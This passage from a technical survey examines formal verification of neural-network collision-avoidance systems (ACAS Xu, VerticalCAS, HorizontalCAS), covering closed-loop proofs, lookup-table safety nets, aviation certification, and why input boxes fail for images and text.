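The once-a-second check can miss an NMAC. At the highest closing speed of 2,400 ft/s, an intruder crosses the 1,000 ft wide NMAC circle in 0.42 seconds, so it can enter and leave between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets slightly.

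They also proved the rounded system safe for one realistic pair of speeds, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder (118 and 110 knots). With both speeds fixed, there were only 38,400 partitions and the proof took 61 seconds, but it does not cover even slightly different speeds.

### What random simulation finds

For comparison, Bak and Tran simulated random encounters over the whole operating range under the same ideal conditions. They ran each batch of 1.5 million simulations a hundred times. With the aircraft at the same height, a batch produced about 17 NMACs on average. With different heights, the average was 0.07, because an NMAC then also requires the right starting value of τ.

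In the NMACs at equal height, the intruder's speed averaged 998 ft/s and the ownship's 133 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures.) In 150 million simulation runs at equal height, no NMAC involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 390 ft/s. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that only extremely fast intruders are dangerous.

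Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, tested how much the collision rate depends on the intruder flying straight. They simulated a million encounters for each setting, with the aircraft at the same height. Their table headings label the results as percentages, but the captions label them as collisions per million. Only the percentages make sense, because many of the figures are below one and a million runs cannot produce a fraction of a collision.

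| Intruder | Collisions per million |
|---|---|
| flies straight | 8 |
| constant weak left turn | 583 |
| constant weak right turn | 599 |
| constant strong left turn | 411 |
| constant strong right turn | 450 |

These figures are for encounters in which the speeds, the intruder's heading and its starting position all vary. A collision is at least 50 times as likely when the intruder turns steadily as when it flies straight, although the exact ratio is uncertain because the straight-flying group had only eight collisions. Assuming straight flight therefore overstates the system's safety more than any other assumption. No system could remove the danger completely, because a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the ownship can always catch it.

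Sheikhi and Bak consider full verification over this range "currently out of reach" and propose a series of easier problems. Bak and Tran had already found collisions in the range, so it is impossible to prove that every encounter is safe. Verification could still identify all the safe encounters.

Forward searches with the original, unrounded networks have covered much smaller sets. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues verified ten encounters, including a head-on approach and two tail chases, each from a small set of starting positions. To save computation, they began shortly before the first turn rather than at the edge of the range, and had the system choose an advisory every two seconds instead of every second. When the position in one tail chase was uncertain in both directions, the sets split so often that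 the program ran out of memory, so they allowed uncertainty in only one direction.

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues also work forwards, using one tool for the network and another, Verse, for the aircraft's motion. Verse uses simulations to estimate how far neighbouring paths can spread, so its guarantee is partly statistical. The intruder again flies straight.

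### Regions computed from the aircraft's motion

A property over a single advisory can still guarantee safety over time if its input set is derived from the aircraft's motion. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) does this for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. VerticalCAS resembles an early version of ACAS Xa, the system for crewed aircraft, and has nine advisories and one network for each previous advisory. Here, an NMAC is a separation of less than 100 ft vertically and less than 500 ft horizontally, and τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

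The simplest kind of region assumes that the ownship follows one advisory for the whole encounter. Suppose it is climbing at v₀ and the advisory requires a climb of at least v₁, which it reaches with acceleration a. Its height gain after t seconds is

v₀t + ½at² until it reaches v₁, and v₁t − (v₁ − v₀)² / 2a afterwards.

For example, if the ownship is in level flight and has to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), it gains about 211 ft in ten seconds by accelerating upward at a quarter of g until it reaches that rate. This is enough to avoid an intruder flying level at the ownship's original height. The safe region of the advisory is the set of all intruder positions that the ownship avoids in this way.

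But this is too strict, because the system can change its advice a second later. The researchers therefore use a larger region, called safeable. An advisory is safeable if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid the intruder with the strongest climb or descent that the system can then advise. The property to check is that the network never gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists.

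If the property holds everywhere, each safeable advisory leads to a state where another safeable advisory exists, until the aircraft have passed each other. An intruder that starts in a safeable position therefore never causes an NMAC, as long as the aircraft move as the model assumes. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties gives this guarantee, because their boxes were not chosen to match the states that the previous advisory leads to.

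The check excludes states where no advisory can prevent an NMAC. This avoids the problem with φ3, which forbids COC even where every advisory leads to an NMAC. Julian and colleagues mention that the computed policy tends to advise COC in such states. This is probably because alerts carry a penalty even when they can't prevent an NMAC. To suppress this behaviour, VerticalCAS uses the advisory for τ = 6 whenever τ is below six seconds.

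The safeable regions have curved edges, which Reluplex cannot handle. The researchers replaced the curves with straight segments that could only enlarge the region to check, then cut the result into thin slices. Each slice has lower and upper bounds on τ and on the ownship's climb rate, but it is not strictly a box because its bounds on the intruder's height can slope with τ.

Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 slices, or 9.4%. (The paper prints 9.14%, apparently with two digits swapped.) In 2,605 of these, about two thirds, the network advised COC although another advisory would have been safeable. One such counterexample lay in the middle of a large COC region, with the intruder close in height and little time left. The researchers consider this a real fault to correct in both the policy and the network.

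Many other counterexamples are less serious. At some points, the region where climbing is unsafeable touches the region where descending is unsafeable, and no other advisory helps nearby. To satisfy the property, the network would have to switch between climbing and descending at exactly that point, which no trained network can be expected to do. The researchers propose checking only states with at least two safeable advisories, so that the network has room to switch. Because of these less serious counterexamples, and because a slice with one bad point counts as much as a slice full of them, the 9.4% figure does not estimate how often the network is dangerous.

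The straight segments might have created false counterexamples, so the researchers ran a second set of 143,048 checks on the network for a previous advisory of COC. They varied the length of the segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds and drew them both inside and outside the curves. Every version produced 1,476 counterexamples. Coarse segments therefore did not cause these failures, probably because most of the failures lie where the edges are almost straight.

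### Proofs for two simpler systems

Julian and Kochenderfer checked whole encounters for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, a similar open-source system that advises turns. They divided the state space into cells and used ReluVal to determine which advisories a network could give in each cell. Starting from the edge of the sensor range, they then computed which cells the aircraft could reach after one second, after two, and so on.

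The method treats every advisory that occurs somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it. The computed set is therefore larger than the true one. If it contains no NMAC, the system is safe, but an NMAC in the set does not prove that the real system is unsafe. When the set stops changing from one second to the next, the result holds for all future time.

Both systems passed under narrow assumptions.

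| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | flies level | flies straight at 185 ft/s |
| Ownship | vertical acceleration within set limits | 200 ft/s, exact turn rates |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Computing time for the networks | 5.5 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Set stops changing after τ = 0 | 29 s | 115 s |

The proof for VerticalCAS allows for quite imprecise flying. It holds if the ownship's vertical acceleration differs from the expected values by up to 5 ft/s², but not at 6 ft/s². However, NMACs became reachable if the pilot could react up to three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advice before the pilot had followed it. Forbidding more than one reversal restored the proof.

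HorizontalCAS had a much smaller margin for error. The proof guaranteed a distance of 1,046 ft, but even slight deviations in the turn rates made an NMAC reachable in the computed set. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks that alert more readily, and proved them safe with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft. They could not prove safety when the two aircraft had the same speed, or when the sensors had a position error of 5%. With the position error, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the system might keep alternating between them.

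These proofs are consistent with the thousands of counterexamples from the safeable regions. The VerticalCAS networks that passed were smaller, had no input for the intruder's climb rate and were checked only against intruders in level flight. The safeable check also covers states that an encounter under the system's control might never reach.

### A domain taken from a proved model

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a model of the physics already proved safe. The model includes a control envelope, a set of rules that permit several actions in each state. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks that no sequence of permitted actions can lead to a collision. The proof relies on an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves if it takes only permitted actions.

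What remains is an open-loop check of the network N:

for every state x in the invariant, the envelope permits the action N(x).

If this holds, the model's guarantee for unlimited time also applies to the network. The input set is the invariant, so nobody has to choose its bounds by hand.

Teuber and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that follows another one. In a simplified version, let p be the gap, v the speed at which the car is closing it, and B the strongest braking. The car can avoid a crash only if the gap exceeds the braking distance:

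p > v² / 2B.

With B = 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to brake at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. No single box matches the set of states where braking can prevent a crash. If a box covers speeds up to 20 m/s and gaps from 10 m upwards, it includes states where no controller could prevent a crash. Raising the minimum gap to 40 m leaves out many states where braking still works.

Solvers for neural networks usually accept only linear bounds, so Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between straight pieces and divide the problem into simple checks. If a solver finds a counterexample, their tool tests it against the exact curves and discards it if it exists only because of the approximation.

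They applied this to the larger VerticalCAS networks, using a model of vertical avoidance that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. They obtained results for eight previous advisories, for intruders in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min |
| The six advisories to climb or descend at a given rate | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |

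In one unsafe case, the network switches from advising a climb to advising a steep descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) six seconds later. For each of the six unsafe networks, the tool listed every region of counterexamples, about 5,000 to 49,000 regions per network. An engineer could use such a list to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller must take over. The exact test was needed for "do not climb" because the straight-line approximation alone had produced false counterexamples.

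The two proofs ignore any COC that the network advises, although COC accounted for about two thirds of all counterexamples in the safeable check. They also assume that the intruder flies level. With climbing or descending intruders, a less complete search found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

Later work on other systems shows the same conflict between realistic motion and unlimited time. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) aimed to prove that a controller keeps a gliding drone near its target path for as long as the drone stays in the air. Of the two tools available, CORA could not handle unlimited time and Marabou could not handle differential equations, so the researchers had to split the problem into one task without the full motion and another with a time limit.

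Many closed-loop tools can only prove results for a limited time because their approximation errors grow with every step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, describes this limit as fundamental, but Julian and Kochenderfer's sets stopped growing, which gave them a result for all time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) puts the usual limit for tools that compute reachable sets at a few hundred steps. Its alternative, similar to that of Teuber and colleagues, is to prove a property of the network with a solver, then use a theorem prover to combine it with a proof about the physical system. It includes such a proof for a system that moves in continuous time, with no limit on how long the system runs.

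Backward search has also remained difficult for networks without rounding. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that no scalable algorithm can compute the exact set of earlier states directly. It therefore computes a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, forming a box that is certain to contain the true set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward searches so that neither has to cover the whole path. Bak and Tran could avoid the problem because rounding reduced each network to a list of cells, and because five numbers are enough to describe an encounter between two aircraft at constant speeds.

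## How could input ranges serve in certifying such a network?

The ten original properties cover little of the operating range, and someone must decide whether each violation matters. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed a design, intended for certification, that avoids both problems. They divide the range into small boxes and try to prove that the network agrees with the lookup table in each one. Wherever the proof fails, the aircraft uses the table. They consider the ten properties insufficient for certification, partly because the properties have no explicit link to the avoidance standard.

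### Input ranges as the operational design domain

In ANITI's presentation *CertifAI* (2023), Pagetti equates the operational design domain of ACAS Xu with predefined input ranges. The presentation makes defining this domain the first step in developing a learned system. Data collection, training and verification come later and all refer back to it.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare two ways of defining the domain for collision avoidance. One lists the network's inputs and their ranges. The other adds conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They choose the first because the ACAS standards state the ranges explicitly, and they regard the two as equivalent for their purposes. This equivalence is debatable because Julian and Kochenderfer found that a pilot's delay of up to three seconds made a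 near mid-air collision (NMAC) reachable in VerticalCAS.

Comparing input boxes with a documented domain can settle some disputes about their relevance. According to Christensen and colleagues, the 2020 standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s, while the prototype's range extends to 1,200 ft/s. φ1 and φ2 require an ownship speed of at least 1,145 ft/s, so their boxes lie entirely outside the standard's domain. Bak and Tran's safety proof covers speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, which are almost entirely outside it. However, the standard requires surveillance of head-on intruders out to 14 nautical miles, which is four nautical miles beyond the prototype's range.

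### Cutting the range into cells

Damour and colleagues use the table's grid to divide the input range into cells. Each cell is a box whose bounds are neighbouring grid values, so the table has an entry at every corner.

They considered only τ = 0, and for most of the work they also fixed the speeds, at 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder. This leaves three inputs (distance, bearing and heading) and 304,000 cells. With both speeds free, there are 36.784 million cells in five dimensions. These counts fit a table with 39 distances, 41 values for each angle and 12 for each speed:

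38 × 40 × 40 cells × 5 previous advisories = 304,000, and 304,000 × 11 × 11 = 36,784,000.

The procedure has four steps.

1. For each cell, collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners. These are the allowed advisories.
2. Try to prove that the network gives only allowed advisories in the cell. The first attempt uses DeepPoly, a fast tool that computes ranges certain to contain the network's scores. The ranges can be too wide, so DeepPoly answers either "proved" or "unknown".
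3. Pass the unknown cells to the slower exact solvers Reluplex and Planet.
4. Put every cell that remains unproved on a list, and store the table entries for it. These entries are the safety net.

In flight, a check module looks up whether the current state lies in a listed cell. If it does, the safety net supplies the advisory. Otherwise, the network does.

In 87% of the cells, all corners have the same advisory, so the network may give only that one. A border between advisories runs through each of the other cells, and there the network may give the advisory of any corner. With this rule, no expert has to judge what is acceptable near a border.

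### One cell in numbers

Christensen and colleagues list the grid of HorizontalCAS, with both speeds fixed at 200 ft/s. One of its cells is

ρ from 1,500 to 2,000 ft, θ from 0 to 9 degrees, ψ from 171 to 180 degrees.

The intruder is straight ahead or slightly to the left, flying in nearly the opposite direction. The aircraft close at about 400 ft/s, so they pass each other in roughly four to five seconds.

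With three inputs, the cell has eight corners. Suppose the table gives strong right at six of them and weak right at the other two. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, so COC, weak left and strong left must never score lowest. It is enough to show that each of these three always scores higher than strong right. The ranges below and the table entries are invented.

| Advisory | Its score minus that of strong right, according to DeepPoly | Result |
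|---|---|---|
| COC | 310 to 940 | ruled out |
| Weak left | 45 to 620 | ruled out |
| Strong left | −30 to 580 | unknown |

An exact solver then searches the cell for an input at which strong left scores better than both right turns. If there is none, the property is proved for that cell. If the solver finds one, for example at 1,960 ft, 0.2 degrees and 179.5 degrees, the cell goes on the list.

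Listing the cell takes 24 bytes, with four bytes for each lower and upper bound on the three inputs. If an intruder later appears at 1,700 ft, with a bearing of 4 degrees and a heading of 176 degrees, the check module finds the cell on the list, and the system uses the nearest table entry, at 1,500 ft, 0 degrees and 180 degrees.

### How many cells were proved

Damour and colleagues tested the original Reluplex networks and two sets they trained themselves. For the 304,000 cells, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per set of networks, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. The failed cells of the Reluplex networks take up 974 kB, or about 40,600 cells at 24 bytes each, so the solvers proved about 87% of the cells.

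The figures for the new networks conflict. The paper's text gives 4.1 and 4.0 kB, or about 170 failed cells each at 24 bytes per cell, while Christensen and colleagues quote 162 and 39 kB from the same study. Even if the 162 kB figure is correct, the solvers proved almost 98% of the cells.

ANITI later reported results for the Reluplex networks and three other sets, including the full five-dimensional version.

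| Networks | Proved, fixed speeds | Time | Proved, all speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 84% | 5 days | – | over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 h | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 90% | 32 h | – | over a month |
| "Deellip" | 92% | 26 min | 92.9% | 3 days |

The choice of network affects the running time far more than the share proved. The "deellip" networks presumably come from a software library of that name, which limits how fast a network's output can change and so makes the output easier to bound over a cell.

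Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying that they are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advisories. Bak and Tran's results cast doubt on this. In three of their four NMACs, the ownship flew at 66 to 83 knots, compared with the fixed 260 knots, and its low speed contributed to the NMAC.

### Failed cells without a verdict

Katz and colleagues had to either accept the counterexamples they found or retrain the network, and DeepSafe relied on the developers to judge which counterexamples were valid. The hybrid design needs no such judgement because it responds in the same way to every failed cell, whether the cell contains a dangerous advisory, a harmless one near a border or a state that no aircraft can reach.

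If a solver runs out of time, the designers can likewise add the undecided cell to the list, which takes only a few bytes. They could even skip the exact solvers and list every cell that DeepPoly leaves undecided, but the safety net would then be larger.

The grid fixes the bounds of every cell in advance, and a cell whose proof fails stays in the domain, so there is no temptation to narrow a box until the proof succeeds.

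### What agreement with the table guarantees

Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because it is part of the standard, and authorities have recognised it. The hybrid system therefore inherits any fault in the table. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, near mid-air collisions occurred with their table as well as with their networks, and proving that a network agrees with the table would not remove the table's collisions.

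In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten original properties on the tables themselves. They report that the tables violate φ1, φ2, φ5 and φ7, and ask whether the tables or such properties should count as the truth about the system.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. As originally stated, φ5 and φ7 apply only when the previous advisory was COC, and the table satisfies both in that case. It violates them only after other advisories. φ1 and φ2 concern the score of COC, but the method of Boniol and colleagues stores only the best advisory, so they must have checked some other requirement. Their verdicts for the two are identical, which suggests that they checked both as a requirement that the best advisory be COC. The other six properties hold wherever they checked them. These include φ8, which one network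 violated in 2017, and the result for φ8 supports Katz and colleagues' view that the fault lay in the network.

The comparison also involves two different tables. The networks imitate the prototype's table of 120 million points, while the five tables that Boniol and colleagues used hold about 450 million by their count. They also found that five of the original networks agree with the table 92 to 99% of the time where it advises COC, but only 57 to 70% where it advises a turn. Some of that gap may come from changes to the table since the prototype. The gap still shows why average agreement is not very informative, because the share of COC advisories varies greatly with distance. According to Damour and colleagues, COC makes up 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 ft, compared with 15% below 5,000 ft.

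Agreement in every cell also does not guarantee identical behaviour, although Damour and colleagues claim that their system's outputs will exactly match the table's. If a cell has strong left at some corners and strong right at others, the network may turn left where the nearest table entry is a right turn. One such difference may be harmless, but it changes the previous advisory at the next step, a second later, and therefore which network is used.

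The allowed set also depends on how the system reads the table between grid points. Boniol and colleagues describe a nearest-point lookup, which can return only the corners' advisories. Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate the scores. With interpolation, an advisory that is second best at every corner could be best in the middle of the cell, and the property would forbid the network from giving it.

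Finally, the proof concerns only the best advisory for a single state. As with φ3, the result may not hold when ACAS Xu combines scores for several possible states of one intruder or for several intruders.

### Does the network still save memory?

Damour and colleagues put the memory for failed cells at about a tenth of that for the networks. Christensen and colleagues quote 122 MB for one set of networks from Damour's study, but a network with six layers of 50 nodes takes 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 of them. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, mentions 23 tables, and 23 such networks take 1.22 MB, so a lost decimal point would explain the 122 MB figure. With a safety net of 162 kB, the total would be about 1.4 MB, compared with 4 GB for the full table.

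However, that safety net covers only one pair of speeds at τ = 0. In ANITI's best result for all speeds, about 2.43 million cells remain unproved. Each five-dimensional cell takes 40 bytes in the same format, so the list would need about 97 MB for τ = 0 alone. Numbering the cells instead of storing their bounds would reduce this to about 10 MB, plus the table entries. Boniol and colleagues cite 65 MB for a network with its safety net when one of the table's parameters is fixed.

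The table is so large partly because it stores five two-byte scores at every point. If only the best advisory matters, one byte per point is enough. For τ = 0 and all five previous advisories, the table then takes 47 MB, about half the size of the 97 MB list.

The same comparison weakens the results of Christensen and colleagues, who published the first open-source safety nets, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

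| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| One byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The last row is calculated from the number of points. In both cases, a plain list of advisories would be smaller than the network and safety net together. Christensen and colleagues instead compare their totals with the 4 GiB table of the full ACAS Xu, which covers far more states. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the plain list.

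Their guarantee holds only at grid points, so the system has to round every input to the nearest one, as in Jia and Rinard's method. Damour and colleagues' proofs, by contrast, also cover all the inputs between grid points.

Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in binary decision diagrams instead of a network. They number the table's grid values in binary, so each state becomes 30 bits. A diagram tests one bit at a time until it reaches an advisory. When two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This saves a lot of memory because large regions of the table have the same advisory. The five diagrams, one per previous advisory, take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total, and reproduce the advisory at every grid point.

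On four small embedded computers, the diagram took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 microseconds for the networks. The diagram also makes properties easy to check. A program builds one diagram for the states to which a property applies, another for the states with a forbidden advisory, and tests whether the two diagrams overlap. The conditions need not form a box. For example, Boniol and colleagues proved that the table always advises COC for a distant intruder directly behind that flies in nearly the same direction and no faster than the ownship.

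For single intruders and rounded inputs, the diagrams are a better solution than a network with a safety net. But they store no scores, so they cannot handle several intruders, and Boniol and colleagues expect that adding scores would make the diagrams much larger. A network that computes scores can handle several intruders, but the cell proofs do not cover that case.

### From cells to a certification argument

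A regulator would need more than proofs about cells. Damour and colleagues built a 120-element assurance case, which is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. One claim in the case is that the designers must identify and mitigate every real situation in which the network is not robust. They identify these situations from the list of failed cells and mitigate them with the safety net. The case also includes possible objections, such as that agreement with a standardised table may not be enough. To address this objection, the researchers compare the hybrid system with the table in simulated encounters.

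In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed the argument further to fit a future industry standard for machine learning in aviation. They based it on an unpublished draft and warned that parts might have to change.

That standard is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, has been preparing it since 2019. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, which the committee seems to have missed. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that June, still lists ED-324 as under development, and Christensen and colleagues call the standard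 "forthcoming" in August 2026. A supporting document is not due until June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also still working on its rules. In November 2025 it opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for three months of comment (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which gives technical guidance and now covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) describes the agency as moving toward requirements for specific domains.

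The second issue, from 2024, is the latest final version of the guidance. Christensen and colleagues summarise it as requiring an applicant to show that the model behaves stably and robustly across the entire operational design domain, including edge and corner cases. The applicant must also bound how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Such statistical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that their safety net reduces this performance gap to zero because they checked every possible input. This is true only if the rounding to grid points counts as part of the system.

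Aircraft can also encounter conditions outside the domain. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, developers must establish a model's limits and show that those limits create no unacceptable risk. EASA includes monitoring in operation among the practical matters aviation authorities should consider.

For ACAS Xu, detecting an out-of-range input takes only a comparison of each value with its two limits. The designers must still decide how the system responds to such an input, as they have for distance, where it gives COC beyond the limit. ANITI distinguishes this kind of monitor, which detects inputs unlike the training data, from one that detects inputs on which the network may fail. For ACAS Xu, the second monitor only has to check whether an input falls in a cell on the list of unproved cells, because every other cell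 has a proof. Both monitors are simple because the inputs have fixed ranges and the table supplies a correct answer for each cell. In a 2022 presentation, Pagetti accordingly called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for a certification strategy.

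## Why can such boxes not be drawn around images or text?

A box can be drawn around an image, but its intervals describe nothing a person would recognise. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs, each with a smallest and a largest value, so 784 intervals form a valid input box that a solver can search. Of the four features that make the ACAS Xu boxes meaningful, only the limited range of each input fully applies to images, and it does not apply to text because words are not numbers.

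### A box around a handwritten 1

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in this 28 × 28 format. If brightness runs from 0 for the black background to 1 for white ink, a bound on one input might require the pixel in row 14, column 14 to be between 0.4 and 0.6. Brightness is a physical quantity, but a reader can't tell from this bound which digit the picture shows, or how large or slanted it is. A pixel means something only together with its neighbours, unlike the distance input in ACAS Xu, where an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away is close whatever the other four inputs are.

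Wide boxes do not help. Suppose the picture shows a 1 as a vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, and a second picture shows the same stroke two columns further right. Both are plainly 1s, so a useful box should include both. The strokes do not overlap, so the pictures differ in 80 pixels, and each of these needs the full range from 0 to 1. Even if those pixels could only be black or white, the box would contain

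2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

pictures. Two of them are the original strokes, and nearly all the rest are speckle in a strip four pixels wide. One is entirely black, so a network that answered "1" throughout the box would have to read a blank picture as a 1. Adding slanted 1s, or 1s in other places, frees more pixels, and eventually the box also has room for 4s and 8s.

A narrow box excludes images that should be in it. If each pixel may change by at most 0.1, the box contains the original stroke with faint noise or dimmed by a tenth, but not the shifted stroke, which would require 80 pixels to change by 1. A small tilt also takes a picture outside the box, because a six-degree rotation moves ink that is ten pixels from the centre by about one pixel.

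No width in between solves the problem. At 0.5, the box around any picture contains the grey picture in which every pixel is 0.5. A network gives that grey picture a single answer, so the network cannot satisfy the property for both a picture of a 1 and a picture of an 8.

There is also no counterpart to the lookup table. MNIST has 60,000 labelled training images, while 256 grey levels per pixel allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ pictures. Most of these are speckle and have no correct digit label. An expert can name the digit in a single picture but cannot approve a whole region without a description of what it contains. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) They point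 out that specifying the plausible inputs would require defining all the images in pixel space that look like a runway.

### What a norm ball proves

The usual substitute starts from one picture x̂ with a known label and takes every input within a fixed distance ε of it:

B(x̂, ε) = all x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε.

This set is a norm ball. If distance means the largest change in any single input, the ball is the narrow box from the example, with the same width for every pixel. The property to verify is that the network gives every point in the ball the label of x̂.

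A norm ball requires only the assumption that small changes to an image don't change its correct label, so nobody has to describe what a 1 looks like. Anyone can check this assumption for a given ε by looking at a few altered pictures. A proof then rules out adversarial examples within the ball, which are images altered, often too faintly to see, so that the network gives a different answer. The proof is useful if an attacker can alter pixels or if the sensor adds noise.

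The proof covers a new handwritten digit only if its image lies in a checked ball, which means it must match a checked image almost pixel for pixel. With ε = 0.1, the balls around all 60,000 training images together fill less than one part in 10⁵⁴³ of the pixel range. The gap is smaller for real digits, because nearly all of that range is speckle, but most new 1s are still outside the balls. Katz, Corso and colleagues add that such noise does not include changes that affect many pixels at once, such as different lighting or skid marks on the runway.

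Researchers usually report the share of test pictures whose balls a solver could verify. If the test pictures are representative, a share of 90% suggests that the network's answer will also stay the same under small changes to about 90% of future pictures. This is a statistical estimate of whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right. A solver could check the ball around each new picture as it arrives, but without a true label, it could not show that the answer is right.

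The size of the ball around an image is also hard to judge, because ε converts only into a change in pixel brightness. In the local robustness tests on ACAS Xu, a reader can convert δ into feet and degrees and judge whether the advisory should change.

### DeepSafe on handwritten digits

DeepSafe offers a direct comparison, because Gopinath and colleagues also applied its search of single-label clusters to a network that reads MNIST digits.

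| | ACAS Xu | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the network | 5 | 784 |
| Labelled examples | 2,662,704 | 60,000 |
| Clusters with several examples | 7,100 | 4,524 |
| Clusters with one example | 146 | 3,029 |
| Clusters searched | 40 | 10 |
| Clusters proved safe | 18 | 0 |

Clustering already worked poorly for the digits. Clusters with a single member make up 40% of the total, compared with 2% for ACAS Xu, and the average cluster has about 8 pictures instead of 367 encounters. So a picture often has no close neighbour of the same digit.

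Each of the ten clusters required nine searches, one for each wrong digit. Reluplex found a counterexample in 88 of the 90 searches. The two exceptions were in the two densest clusters, and both concerned the digit with the lowest score at the cluster's centre. A counterexample is an image for which the wrong digit outscored the right one, though it may not have scored highest of all ten. The network's answer is wrong in either case, so every cluster contains misclassified images.

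Gopinath and colleagues turned the counterexamples back into pictures and inspected them. The ones they published include 1s that the network classifies as 3, 4 and 8. People could therefore judge individual counterexamples, but the filter that the ACAS Xu developers suggested has no equivalent for images, because a picture has no heading or speed to hold fixed.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs, because the ACAS Xu network also had 44 times as many labelled examples. Gopinath and colleagues were not surprised by the result, since digit networks were already known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. They suggest that many single-example clusters can be a sign of either too little data or many redundant inputs. For redundant inputs, the researchers would cluster at a later layer, where fewer and more relevant quantities describe the picture.

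### Boxes around sentences

Before a network processes text, an embedding model converts each word or sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A box can bound each number, but the numbers have no units, and most points in the box are not the vector of any sentence. There is also no way to convert a point in the box back into a sentence.

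In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap and measure its effects on two small classifiers. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which the law may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical queries, which a chatbot may have to decline. Each classifier receives 30 numbers from the embedding model. By calculation, each has about 4,200 parameters, a third as many as one ACAS Xu network, so network size is not the main obstacle.

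The researchers drew boxes in several ways and measured the share of boxes in which a solver, ERAN, could prove that the classifier always gives the right class. They also measured the share of new sentences that fall inside any box. They produced these sentences with programs that misspell, drop or reorder words and, for the medical data, also rephrase the queries. This gave 144,500 questions about robots and 11,209 medical queries.

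| Boxes | Robot: proved | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| ±0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| one box for the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| around each sentence and altered versions of it | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

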